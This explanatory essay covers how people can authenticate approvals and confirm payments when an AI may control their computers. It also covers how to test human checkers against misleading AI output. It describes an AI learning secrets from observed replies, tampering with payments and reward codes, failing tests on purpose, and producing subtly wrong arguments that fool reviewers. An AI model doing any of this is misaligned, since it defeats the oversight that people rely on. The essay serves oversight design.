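Suppose the director adds up the secret digits for the letters he receives and replies with the last digit of the total. If the AI sees him answer GM with 0, MS with 2 and GMS with 9, it can work out all three digits from those three replies. Adding S to GM changes the reply from 0 to 9, so S is 9. Adding G to MS changes the reply from 2 to 9, so G is 7. M must then be 3, because 7 + 3 ends in 0.

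The full map falls in the same way. Each reply is an equation, and a computer can solve 26 equations with 26 unknowns almost instantly. Some challenges add nothing to what earlier ones revealed, so with five random letters per challenge the AI usually needs about 30 replies. (It never learns the whole map, because adding 2 to every secret digit leaves every five-letter answer unchanged. But maps that always give the same answers are equally useful to an impostor.)

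A better rule can't avoid this limit entirely. A one-digit reply carries at most 3.32 bits and the map holds 86, so the AI needs at least 26 replies to single out the map. Soon after that, usually only one map fits everything it has seen.

*Lighting Two Candles With One Flame* (Chakraborty and Mondal, 2017) describes leakage as a shrinking set of possible secrets. In a simple scheme from the paper, a person finds one secret character on a grid of 64 cells in four colours and presses the button of that colour. The grid changes colours six times per login. An observer is left with 16 possible characters after the first press, about five after the second, and almost always one after the sixth. An observer who has narrowed the set to two characters can try one without waiting for more presses.

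The director and the clerk can replace their secret before too much of it leaks. Or they can use a rule for which finding the one map that fits requires more computing power than the AI has.

### How many replies are safe

Blum and Vempala (2015), in *Publishable Humanly Usable Secure Password Creation Schemas*, assume that everyone knows the rule, that only the secret is private, and that the observer has seen only a few replies. Their measure of security, *Q*, counts those replies. By their 2017 definition, a rule has security *Q* if an observer who has seen the replies to fewer than *Q* random challenges has less than a 1/10 chance of answering the next one, even with unlimited computing power.

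Their simplest rule is to reply with the secret digit for each letter. If the clerk sends six different letters, a blind guess has a one in a million chance of being right. But each reply reveals six digits outright. After four replies, the AI can answer a new random challenge 9% of the time, and after five, 17% of the time, so *Q* is 5. With one challenge a week, the director and the clerk would need a new secret every month.

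A threshold of 1/10 is lenient for someone who approves payments. A single observed reply raises the AI's chance of answering correctly from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 3,200. The measure also doesn't work for one-digit replies, because a blind guess is right 1/10 of the time before the observer has seen anything.

Blum and Vempala's more elaborate rule, Skip-To-My-Lou, hides part of the calculation. The person starts with the digit for the word's last letter, then adds the digit for each letter in turn, keeping only the last digit of each total and sending it only if it is below 5. For GMAIL, the starting total is 2, the digit for L.

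| Letter added | New total | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| G (7) | 9 | Nothing |
| M (3) | 2 | 2 |
| A (1) | 3 | 3 |
| I (9) | 2 | 2 |
| L (2) | 4 | 4 |

The reply is 2324. The AI doesn't know which totals the person left out, so it can't write down its equations directly. Blum and Vempala's formula gives 23 operations for a five-letter word, but it counts one addition too few, and 28 is closer. At half a second to a second each, 28 operations take 14 to 28 seconds. Blum and Vempala report no error rate or value of *Q* for this rule. They know of no way to recover the secret in fewer than 10²⁴ steps, but haven't proved that none exists.

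The rule is also weak against blind guessing. About one five-letter challenge in 32 produces no total below 5, so an impostor who sends an empty reply passes about 3% of the time. The clerk should use longer words and avoid words with short answers.

### Wrong answers on purpose

In 2001 Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum proposed a different defence, which Blocki and colleagues describe. The secret is a set of positions in a row of digits. The person adds the digits at those positions and replies with the last digit of the total, but occasionally sends a random digit instead.

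Suppose the director's secret positions are 3, 8, 12 and 17, and the clerk sends this row:

4 1 **7** 0 9 2 6 **5** 3 8 1 **9** 4 7 0 3 **2** 8 5 6

The digits in bold add up to 23, so he replies 3. He recalls four positions, finds four digits and does three additions, which makes 11 steps.

The random replies make some of the AI's equations false, and it doesn't know which. If he sends a random digit one time in five, 82% of his replies are correct, since a random digit is correct one time in ten. For a row of 20 digits, the AI needs 20 correct equations. Any 20 replies are all correct about 2% of the time, so a computer can try different sets until one works. For a row of 200 digits, it would need 200 correct replies, and the chance that a randomly chosen set is all correct is less than one in 10¹⁷.

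The row must therefore be long, and the secret must contain many positions. There are about 10²² ways to choose 15 positions out of 200, but Blocki and colleagues point out a shortcut that needs only about 200^7.5, or 2 × 10¹⁷, steps. With 10,000 processors each doing ten million steps a second, that would take three weeks. The director would have to find and add 15 digits for every reply.

Chauhan, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *BehavioCog*, quote 20 rounds and 660 seconds, or 33 seconds a round, for the Hopper-Blum scheme to reduce a guesser's chance of success to one in a million. Twenty rounds are enough if each reply is 0 or 1 and all must be right, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. But the scheme includes deliberate errors, so a real login would need more rounds and take longer. If there were ten possible replies and the director answered at random one time in five, the clerk could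 ask for 13 replies and accept if at least nine were right. A guesser would then succeed about once in two million attempts, and a director who made no accidental mistakes would pass 93% of the time. Chakraborty and Mondal count the scheme among those that most people could not use.

The director should also not decide for himself when to send a random digit. Blocki and colleagues warn that the hidden equations might become easy to solve if people supply the randomness, because people are bad at being random. Rolling a ten-sided die out of sight would fix this. Hopper and Blum proposed a version without random replies, but Blocki and colleagues call it much less secure.

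All of this assumes that the AI only watches. If it can send the director the same row repeatedly, his most common reply will be the right one, so the random digits no longer protect him.

### Letting some digits choose others

Blocki and colleagues avoid both random replies and long rows. Their challenge has 14 items, which can be pictures or letters. Ten of them form a numbered list, two tell the person which item on the list to use, and the last two go straight into the sum. Suppose the clerk sends this list, followed by G and Q, then S and E:

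| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | D | K | T | B | W | H | N | C | P |

1. The director recalls that G is 7 and Q is 7, and adds them to get 14. He keeps the 4. (Three operations.)
2. He finds item 4 on the list, which is B. (One operation.)
3. He recalls that B is 2, S is 9 and E is 5, and adds them to get 16. He replies 6. (Five operations.)

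That makes nine operations, which Blocki could do in 7.5 seconds. He and his co-authors report no error rate.

The AI sees the 6 but doesn't know which of the ten letters went into it, because that depends on G and Q, which are secret too. Blocki and colleagues conjecture that for a map of *n* digits, an observer with realistic computing power needs about *n* to the power 1.5 replies to recover it, or 1,000 replies for 100 digits. They prove the bound for a broad class of statistical methods and treat equation-solving separately, but a method outside both could still work. Blocki's doctoral thesis, *Usable Human Authentication* (2014), claims that an observer who has seen about 100 ten-digit passwords can't compute another except with very low probability.

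The conjecture describes how the number grows but does not give its exact value for a small map, so Blocki and colleagues also attacked their own rule with a general-purpose solver on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Secret digits | 50 replies | 100 replies | 300 replies | 1,000 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 23.5 hours | 40 minutes | 4.5 hours | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
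| 30 | Not tried | Failed | 2.3 hours | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 50 | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Failed | 7 hours |
| 100 | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Failed |

"Failed" means that the solver found nothing in two and a half days. The director's 26 letters are clearly too few, since the solver recovered the whole map from 50 replies within a day. The failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because an AI system could have far more computing power than one desktop with four gigabytes of memory. Blocki and colleagues offered $20 for each of 18 harder puzzles of this kind, and as of the 2016 version of their paper, only their own solver had cracked one.

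They also assume that the observer doesn't choose the challenges. An AI that controls the director's computer and can show him its own challenges might work out the map from a number of replies roughly proportional to the map's size.

### How other people managed

Chauhan and colleagues studied 41 people who used a scheme they had not designed. Each participant had 14 secret emojis from a set of 180. A challenge showed 30 emojis, each with a number from 0 to 4. The participant added the numbers on the secret emojis, divided the sum by five and took the remainder as the answer. If no secret emojis appeared, which happens in about 7% of challenges, any reply was allowed. The participant used a touch screen to handwrite a word that stood for the answer, and a program checked the handwriting.

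At best, the calculation took 12 seconds on average and the writing took six. Two rounds took less than 38 seconds and gave about as much protection as a four-digit PIN. None of the participants who tried to imitate others from video recordings succeeded. But even under the best conditions, people got 15% of the emoji sums wrong. Redesigned training kept the error rate at 14% after a week's gap.

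The handwriting would help little against the AI in the director's case, because Chauhan and colleagues assume that the phone is secure, and an AI that controls the phone could copy the strokes. Without the handwriting, a guesser is right about a quarter of the time, so it takes 11 rounds and over two minutes to cut the chance of guessing every answer to one in a million. If people get 15% of the sums wrong, only 17% of honest users would pass all 11 rounds.

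Samadi and colleagues' crowd workers had an easier task, because they only replaced letters and did no arithmetic. Even so, many relied on the button that displayed their secret. In the last session, a month after learning, 3 of the original 32 people with a random letter map logged in without the button. So did 6 of the 34 people whose rule was to replace each letter with the next consonant after it in three memorised words. This rule needed almost no memorising, but its *Q* is 3 or 4, compared with 6.6 for the random map. Some participants may have pressed the button for convenience or dropped out for unrelated reasons, so these figures are a lower limit on how many people could log in from memory.

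### Schemes that did not hold up

Manuel Blum once proposed a mental hash, a rule for turning a website's name into a password. Cook describes it for a general audience in *Mental hash function*. The person memorises a digit for each letter and a random reordering of the ten digits. They use the first to turn the name into digits, add the first and last of these, and look up the total's last digit in the reordering to get the first digit of the password. For each later digit of the password, they add the previous result to the next digit of the name and look up the total in the same way. Cook now warns readers that the method is insecure. A repetitive name can produce a repetitive password, which an attacker who chooses the names can exploit, and Rob Shearer showed in the comments that such an attacker can easily recover the whole secret.

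The general problem is that each digit of the password is also an input to the next step, so the observer can follow the entire calculation. Skip-To-My-Lou hides about half the totals, but this isn't always enough. Blum and Vempala built a random-number generator on the same idea and showed that about three hours of computing can break it for ten-digit inputs. Their argument doesn't work for 20-digit inputs.

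Chauhan and colleagues report that later research also showed a scheme by Weinshall to be insecure. That scheme took 11 rounds and two minutes to reduce the chance of a correct guess to one in a million. In their own scheme, Chauhan and colleagues had to avoid having people reply 0 whenever none of their secret emojis appeared. Otherwise 0 would come up too often, and an observer could use the excess to work out which emojis were secret.

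These failures are a good reason not to invent a private rule and rely on its obscurity. An AI that has collected hundreds of replies can test far more candidate rules than a person can think of.

### The price of a one-in-a-million guess

A blind guesser has a one in a million chance of getting six replies right if each reply is one decimal digit. Six replies take 45 seconds at 7.5 seconds each. In the table below, an approval is one complete set of replies.

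| Rule | Secret | Replies per approval | Time | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digit for each of six letters | 26 digits | One, of six digits | 9–18 s | About 5 approvals |
| Sum of five secret digits | 26 digits | 6 | 45 s | About 5 approvals |
| Digits that choose others, Blocki and colleagues | 26 digits | 6 | 45 s | About 8 approvals and a day of computing |
| Same rule | 100 digits | 6 | 45 s | More than 1,600 approvals, for a desktop with 2.5 days |
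| Hopper and Blum, one random reply in five | 15 positions out of 200 | 13, at least 9 right | About 7 minutes | No tested figure |
| Emoji sums without handwriting, Chauhan and colleagues | 14 emojis out of 180 | 11 | Over 2 minutes | About 80 approvals, by conjecture |

None of these rules is at once quick, easy to memorise and safe for years. To get more security, people have to memorise a larger secret, do more steps or answer more challenges. For example, Blocki and colleagues suggest a stronger version of their rule for someone whose computer records every keystroke for life. The smallest version that meets their condition takes 33 operations per digit. At Blocki's speed, six digits would take nearly three minutes.

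Mistakes make this trade-off worse. With a 1% error rate per operation, the director gets all six digits right 58% of the time under the nine-operation rule, but only 14% of the time under the 33-operation rule. The clerk can instead ask for eight digits and allow one mistake. The director then passes 85% of the time under the nine-operation rule, while a blind guesser still succeeds less than once in a million attempts. The two extra digits add 15 seconds and give the AI two more replies to learn from.

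The 100-digit map looks best in theory, but the main evidence that a person can learn one is that Blocki did so in about two hours, while the crowd workers struggled with 20 letters.

### Authorising an AI's reward

In a 2013 exchange on an internet forum, one participant suggested using cryptography to stop an AI from giving itself rewards. The AI would receive a reward only with a valid code, and people would control the key. Another participant asked what they would physically do. If they pressed a button, the AI could hold it down with a paperweight. If the AI had sensors everywhere, it would see every keystroke, and the only secrets left would be in people's heads. People would then have to compute the signature in their heads too, which the second participant doubted anyone could do.

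This doubt is justified for standard signatures. Signing with RSA, a widely used method, typically requires about 3,000 multiplications of 617-digit numbers. Each of these requires about 380,000 single-digit multiplications, so a person doing one a second would take more than 30 years to produce one signature.

But people can improve on a button without computing a signature, because a paperweight that can hold down a button can't answer a fresh challenge. Unlike a signature, though, the answer can't be checked using only public information. If a machine grants the rewards, it has to store the director's secret to check his replies, so an AI that breaks into the machine can get the secret without him.

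Blocki and colleagues offer two ways around this. In the first, the machine stores only hashes of the correct replies to challenges prepared in advance. But an AI that steals the hash of a six-digit reply and makes ten million guesses a second can try all million possibilities in a tenth of a second, so the replies would have to be longer and the hash deliberately slow to compute. The second is a program that contains a signing key and signs a message only after the person correctly answers a challenge derived from that message. This would let people produce real signatures by doing a few sums. However, it depends on hiding the key inside a program that the AI can read and run, and somebody has to set up the program on a machine they trust.

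The participant who raised the objection also worried that people leak their thoughts, for example by silently mouthing words. This concern seems reasonable for mental arithmetic. A camera that followed the director's eyes might show which of the ten letters he looked up, or which positions in Hopper and Blum's row he was reading. The studies of these schemes didn't test for such leaks.

The forum's other participant replied that an AI able to hide sensors in the most secure places could just as well put implants in people's brains. Mental keyed functions therefore help only in a narrow case, where an AI can watch everything outside a person's head but can't see inside it, and can't threaten or deceive the person into answering. If people can keep a sheet of paper or a small device out of the AI's sight, they can use much stronger codes with less effort.

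Dividing control among several people, one of the suggestions from the forum, also works with mental arithmetic. Suppose each of three board members has a separate secret and passes the eight-digit test 85% of the time. If all three must pass, the board succeeds only 61% of the time. If two are enough, it succeeds 94% of the time, and the AI would have to learn two secrets instead of one.

If the board gives rewards only a few times a year, its members don't need arithmetic. They can memorise a separate random phrase for each occasion, an option the forum participants also considered. Someone who sees a used phrase learns nothing about the next one. But if the AI controls the machine that carries the phrase, it could attach the phrase to a different decision from the one the board approved.

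## Confirming messages and approvals through a machine that may be compromised

A correct reply shows the clerk that the director approved something, but not that he approved the payment in front of her. Both of them rely on his computer, which displays the payment to him and sends his reply to her. If an AI system controls that computer, he may read the details of one payment and approve another.

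Strong cryptography doesn't stop a compromised computer from changing what a user signs. In *KHAP*, King, dos Santos and Xuan describe a traveller who signs a memo on a borrowed computer at a conference. Her smartcard holds her signing key, but she can't see what the card receives. If the computer shows her one memo and sends the card another, the card produces a valid signature on a memo she has never read.

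### When a person needs a trusted device

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out which arrangements let a person communicate safely through a dishonest computer. Their model has four parties: the person, the computer, a remote server such as a bank's, and a trusted device. The person can't reach the server directly. An attacker can read, change or invent anything that passes through the computer. Any other links are secure, except that an attacker can replay old messages on them.

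The person can send, receive, compare, join and separate messages, and make up random values. They remember everything and make no mistakes, but they can't do cryptography. These assumptions are generous. A year later, *Modeling human errors in security protocols* (Basin, Radomirovic and Schmid, 2016) addressed human error.

A channel is authentic if the receiver can tell who sent a message and that nobody altered it, and confidential if nobody else can read it. Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer prove that each goal in the table below is possible only under the conditions listed beside it, except for the last row, which shows one way to manage without a device.

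| What the person wants to do | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Send any message authentically | A route to the server, a link to or from the device, and a device that can both take in and give out information |
| Send any message authentically and confidentially | A way to enter the message into the device, and a route from the device to the server |
| Receive any message authentically | A route from the server, and the same kind of device as in the first row |
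| Receive any message authentically and confidentially | A route from the server to the device, and a device that shows the message |
| Send a message from a list agreed in advance, authentically and confidentially | Codes that the person reads from the device and a route to the server, or the arrangement in the second row |
| Send one prearranged message without a device | Two secrets shared with the server |

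A password can't replace the device in the first row, because the computer could attach the password to a different payment. The director needs to send something that depends on both the secret and the payment, but the person in this model can't compute it.

The device can also work without a keypad. The director types his payment into the computer, which passes it to a device with a small screen. The device shows the payment and a code computed from the payment and a key it shares with the bank. If the payment shown is the one he typed, he enters the code into the computer. The bank then computes the code for the payment it received and compares it with the one he entered. The computer can read the payment but can't change it without the director or the bank noticing.

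A printed sheet also counts as a device. In one voting system, each voter receives a sheet with a random code for each candidate and types in the code for their choice. The computer doesn't have the list, so it can't work out which candidate the code stands for or find the codes for the others. This works because the voter and the election authority agreed on the list beforehand. If the director had a sheet with one code for "approve" and another for "refuse", it would protect his answer but not the request, which still reaches him through the computer. The sheet can't confirm a new request because it was printed before the request was made.

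### What mental arithmetic would change

The two shared secrets in the last row work like a codeword. If the director and the bank have agreed that "walnut" means a particular payment, he can send "walnut" through any computer, but only once. Basin and colleagues think this is of little practical interest because people would usually read such words from a sheet.

The result for authentic messages assumes that people can't do cryptography, so it would change if they could compute a keyed function mentally. If the director could compute a code in his head from the payment and a memorised secret, he could authenticate any payment without a device, although the computer could still read it.

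The rules for answering random challenges don't work well for confirming payments. In Blocki and colleagues' rule, only one of the ten listed letters affects the reply, so changing one of them leaves the reply the same at least nine times in ten. The director needs a rule in which every digit of the payment affects the reply, and he has to apply it to the payment itself, not to a challenge that the computer claims to have derived from it.

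Suppose the payment has an eight-digit account number and a five-digit amount. Under a simple rule, the payer memorises a random digit for each of the ten values that each of the 13 places can take, 130 digits in all. He recalls the 13 that apply, adds them, and sends the last digit of the total. An AI that alters the payment has a one in ten chance of sending the right digit with it.

This takes 25 operations, or 25 seconds at one per second. With a 1% error rate per operation, he gets the digit right 78% of the time. A six-digit code would need six such lists and 150 operations, so it would take two and a half minutes and he would get it right 22% of the time. Each list is safe for only one payment, because the codes are sums that a computer can solve. A small device is the better choice.

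Functions that people compute in their heads may be more useful for limiting the damage from a compromised computer. *Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange* (Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues, 2017) combines such a function with standard cryptography. If someone logs in once from a fully compromised terminal, their past and future sessions from uncompromised terminals stay secure. This guarantee doesn't cover a payment made on the compromised terminal.

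### How a short code binds two ends of a channel

Comparing two short codes is probably the most practical check for a person, because the device does the calculating. Suppose the director and the clerk each have a phone they trust, but an AI controls the network between them. The phones exchange encryption keys, and each computes a code, called a fingerprint, from the keys it has sent and received. The two people then have to compare the codes in a way the AI can't interfere with, such as meeting in person. If the AI has substituted its own keys, the codes should differ. If the codes match, the keys can protect everything the two people send each other afterwards.

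A forger can often generate keys in private until one produces the right code. In *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Verification of Word-based Key Fingerprints*, Livsey, Petrie and colleagues (2021) used five words from the Trustwords list. The list has 65,536 entries, so each word stands for 16 bits and five words hold 80 bits. The table compares this with shorter lists, for a forger with 10,000 processors that each try ten million keys a second.

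| Five words from a list of | Bits | Chance of a random match | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40 | 1 in a trillion | 11 seconds |
| 2,048 | 55 | 1 in 36 million billion | 4 days |
| 65,536 | 80 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 380,000 years |

These figures apply only if the clerk compares all five words. If the clerk compares only three, the forger needs to match only 48 bits, which takes less than 47 minutes even with the longest list.

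Codes can be much shorter if the forger can't search for a match in private. To prevent that search, one phone first commits to its key by sending a hash of it, and reveals the key only after receiving the other phone's. A forger in the middle then has to choose its own keys before it can work out the codes, so it gets one blind guess per attempt. *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) describes calling apps that use this method with codes of two words or four characters. Two words from a 256-word list give a forger one chance in 65,536. WhatsApp's codes, which people can compare at any time, had 60 digits.

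A commitment also prevents the forger from searching for a near match. If each code is three words from a 256-word list, a false code matches the true one in two or more places only about once in 22,000 attempts. The person therefore usually only has to notice that the codes are completely different.

### How well people compare codes

Livsey and colleagues had 62 people compare pairs of five-word codes. Each person compared 20 pairs by reading both codes and 20 by reading one while listening to a recording of the other. Two pairs in each set of 20 were simulated attacks, in which three of the five words matched. When participants answered correctly, they took a median of 5.5 seconds to reject an attack and a little over 6 to accept a match, with no significant difference between reading and listening.

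The median participant missed no attacks in either condition, but this shows only that at least half the participants caught both attacks. People could still have missed 29% of attacks on average. Livsey and colleagues say the attacks were too easy to spot.

The median participant wrongly rejected one of 17 matching codes when listening and none when reading, perhaps because an unfamiliar word is easier to mishear than to misread. Participants still found that listening took less effort.

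Dechand and colleagues measured miss rates in a larger group, asking 1,047 people recruited online to each compare codes in four formats, with one simulated attack per format. Each code had 112 bits, and the forged codes matched 80 of them.

| Format | Average time | Attacks missed | Matching codes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and digits, hexadecimal | 11.2 s | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Letters and digits, Base32 | 10.2 s | 8.5% | 2.6% |
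| Digits only | 10.6 s | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Words from the 256-word PGP list | 13.0 s | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| Words from the larger Peerio list | 8.7 s | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Made-up sentences | 12.3 s | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Of these formats, only sentences keep the false acceptance rate below 5% when one person compares once, although their advantage over the Peerio words could be due to chance. If the director and the clerk both compare a code of digits, and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.4% of attacks.

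Real users may do worse. The results exclude 46 people who failed control questions in which the two codes were obviously different. In a preliminary study, participants who encountered attacks more often also caught more of them, but people outside an experiment hardly ever encounter one.

Pictures aren't clearly better than text. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) tested eight formats using codes that were similar but not identical. Livsey and colleagues report that the picture formats varied in performance, while text formats had some of the lowest error rates.

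A longer code protects better against a search but gives the person more to overlook. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* notes that earlier studies had not measured this trade-off, and suggests that four digits may be enough to pair two household devices at short range if the devices use fresh keys only once. A short code with a commitment is therefore a better choice for designers than a long code without one.

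### Checks that rely on what AI cannot do

King and colleagues designed a scheme to work without a device. The person and the server share an ordered list of scenes, such as a kitchen, a beach and a railway station. To confirm a payment, the server picks a three-dimensional model of a kitchen, places the payment details in it as an object, chooses a random camera position and produces a picture. It then does the same for the beach and the station. The person reads the payment details and checks that the right scenes appear in the right order. In another version, the person hears the message in an artificial voice they have learned to recognise, with noise added to confuse speech recognition programs.

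To change the payment, an attacker would have to replace the text in every picture without spoiling the scene, or imitate the voice. King and colleagues believed that the programs of their time couldn't do this, and they explicitly defined a hard problem in terms of current programs. Today, image generators can rewrite text in a picture, and voice-cloning programs can imitate a speaker from a short recording. An AI that recognises the scenes also learns the whole secret list from one message.

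Any design of this kind stops working once AI systems acquire the ability it assumes they lack. Cryptographers can prepare for faster computers by using longer keys, but adding noise to a picture or recording to defeat a better AI also makes it harder for the person to make out. Testing whether the design still works is also difficult, because a dishonest AI could fail the test on purpose.

Comparing codes by telephone now has the same weakness. Livsey and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter what the two people tell each other. On a call, this is true only if the director and the clerk recognise each other's voices and the AI can't imitate them. They should compare codes in person instead, which isn't much trouble because they need to do it only once for each pair of keys.

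### Confirming one payment with a separate device

Suppose the director wants to pay a new supplier 48,200 euros. The bank installed a key on a device with a screen and handed him the device in person. The device receives the payment details from his computer, but the AI can't change the device's program or what it shows.

1. Before opening the payment, he writes the supplier's name, account number and amount on paper. He copies them from a source that the AI can't alter, such as a printed contract that the supplier gave him.
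2. He enters the payment on the computer, which passes it to the device.
3. The device shows the name, account number and amount, together with a payment number that it has never used before. It also shows a six-digit code computed from all of these.
4. He compares every character of the name, account number and amount with the paper, ticking off the digits in groups of three or four.
5. If anything differs, he stops and tells the bank in person. If everything agrees, he types the code into the computer.
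6. The bank computes the code for the payment it has received and pays only if the codes match. It accepts each payment number once and blocks the device after three wrong codes.
7. The bank returns a receipt with its own code, which the device checks before showing that the payment has gone through.

The payment number is necessary because Basin and colleagues' definition of an authentic message doesn't rule out repeats. Without it, the computer could send the same payment and code to the bank twice.

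Without the key, the AI has only a three in a million chance of getting an altered payment accepted in three tries. There is a much greater risk that the director will overlook a difference between two codes. No study has measured this exact task, but in Dechand and colleagues' study, participants missed the difference in 6.3% of pairs of nearly matching numeric codes.

A device with a keypad would reduce this risk. The director could type the details from the paper into the device, which would compute the code from what he typed. If he made a mistake, the code usually wouldn't match the payment the computer sent, so the bank would refuse the payment. His mistakes would mostly cause false rejections instead of false acceptances.

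Even with this procedure, the computer can read the payment. It can also delay or block it, although the director will notice that no receipt arrives. Anyone who steals the device can approve payments unless it also requires a PIN. If the account number on the paper is wrong, perhaps because the AI prepared the contract, every comparison will succeed and the money will go to the wrong account. The procedure also doesn't stop the director from typing the code without reading the details.

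A small screen can't show a 40-page contract. If the device shows only a code for the contract, a match means that the device and the bank have the same text, but not that the director read that text on his computer. He has to read the contract on paper or on a larger trusted device, and that device must compute the code from the same text.

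## Testing the checkers and keeping them accurate

The bank can calculate how often it will accept a guessed code, but not how often the director will overlook a changed digit in an account number. Every error bound for a human checker depends on the execution reliability, *c*, which a designer can estimate only by watching people carry out the check.

### How many trials it takes

The basic test is to give the checker cases whose answers the designer already knows. For the conference, the designer could take old schedules, move some sessions so that they clash, mix these schedules with sound ones, and count the organiser's mistakes in checking them. Deliberate errors like these are called planted faults.

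A checker with a reliability of exactly 0.99 has a 4.95% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake, because 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495. Therefore, 299 correct trials in a row support a *c* of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, while 298 are just too few. If the checker makes a mistake, supporting the same value requires more trials.

| Value of *c* to support | Trials with no mistakes | Trials with one mistake | Trials with two mistakes |
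|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The designer has to choose a row and a column before the test starts, because a checker who can keep going until the record looks good enough will often pass by luck. Allowing two mistakes is sensible if there is time. Someone who errs once in 1,000 checks will fail a test of 299 trials with no mistakes allowed 26% of the time, but will fail a test of 628 trials with two allowed only 3% of the time. At 45 seconds a check, the shorter test takes under four hours and the longer one nearly eight. Supporting a *c* of 0.999 takes 2,995 trials without a mistake, or about 37 hours.

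A checker with a perfect score can still have a high miss rate. Suppose a test has 300 items, only 15 of them faulty, and the checker judges all 300 correctly. Someone who misses 18% of faults would catch all 15 about one time in twenty, so the designer can't rule out a miss rate of 18%. Someone who approved every item unread would score 95%. The designer should count faulty and sound items separately, and needs 299 of each, all judged correctly, to show with 95% confidence that each error rate is below 1%.

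Yes-or-no questions also make checkers seem more reliable than they are. A person who does the check properly 68% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise is right 84% of the time. Asking which two sessions clash removes most of the lucky guesses.

Each checker needs a separate test, because a group's average can hide its weakest members. The tests should also have the same screen, tools, interruptions and deadline as real checks.

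### Replies written to mislead

These measurements show how well people check the replies used in the trials. But *c* has to hold for any reply a dishonest prover might write, and trials with only honest replies don't test whether people catch its tricks.

An experiment with human liars shows how large the gap can be. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, most of them student debaters, took turns as judges and experts. The judge chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a science fiction story they hadn't read. In one condition, a single expert who had read the story defended an answer chosen at random, so the expert was dishonest about half the time. The judge could question the expert and see short, verified quotations.

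Judges were wrong in 26% of the 96 sessions with a human adviser, and in 40% of the sessions where the adviser was dishonest. If the adviser was honest in half of the sessions, judges were wrong in about 12% of those, which is the error rate that a test with only honest advisers would have found.

Testing checkers with a poor liar is no better. When GPT-4 acted as the adviser, judges were wrong in only 13% of sessions where it defended the wrong answer, and in 26% of those where it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's weakness at arguing for falsehoods. A designer who relied on these trials would be unprepared for a system that was better at it.

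Training can make a system better at convincing a checker that wrong answers are right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They rewarded it in one role for right solutions that convinced a much smaller model, and in another for wrong solutions that did. After each round, they retrained the smaller model on the new solutions, which made it harder to fool, and the wrong solutions became subtler.

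In one problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon covers 400. The wrong solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The other steps are right. People judged the wrong solutions less accurately as training went on, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

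The main experiment tested the right-solution role. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 raters 45 seconds per solution, without paper or a calculator, and collected 15,983 judgments. Training the model only to reach the right answer made its solutions hard to follow, and the raters grew slower and less accurate. When the model was trained to convince the smaller model, the raters' accuracy and speed improved over the training rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems than it had before, though fewer than the model trained only for right answers.

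A system trained to be checkable can make the person's job easier, and one trained to mislead can supply planted faults that are harder to spot than any a colleague would think of. But the accuracy reported in this work can't serve as a value for *c*, because the researchers left out four raters who did no better than chance, and an organisation that hasn't tested its checkers doesn't know which of them to leave out.

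The value also goes out of date as the AI changes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes a system to produce work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss. If an AI learns from its checkers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the faults they catch. The designer should repeat the trials whenever the AI changes, using misleading replies from the new version.

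### How well people judge an AI's arguments

Judging an argument is harder than comparing two clock times. The experiments below compare debate, in which two systems defend opposite answers, with advice from a single system. They give a rough idea of what to expect when no narrower check exists.

Besides the sessions with one adviser, Michael and colleagues ran 154 debates between people and 87 between two copies of GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with GPT-4 Turbo in both roles. They recruited and trained 30 judges, then kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations, so their results come from a selected group.

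In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, and each judged only one debate.

| Experiment | What the judges had | Right answers |
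|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate between people | 84% |
| | One human adviser | 74% |
| | Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 78% |
| | GPT-4 as the only adviser | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | No help | 60% |
| | One AI adviser | 78% |
| | AI debate | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI debate | 58%, up from 41% before it |
| | One AI adviser | 49%, down from 51% |

In the last experiment, debate raised the judges' accuracy only from below chance to slightly above it. The older experiments gave judges verified quotations from the story, while Carro and colleagues' judges had only the arguments and their prior beliefs. This probably explains part of the difference in results. The designer should ask debaters for evidence that the judge can verify, not just for arguments.

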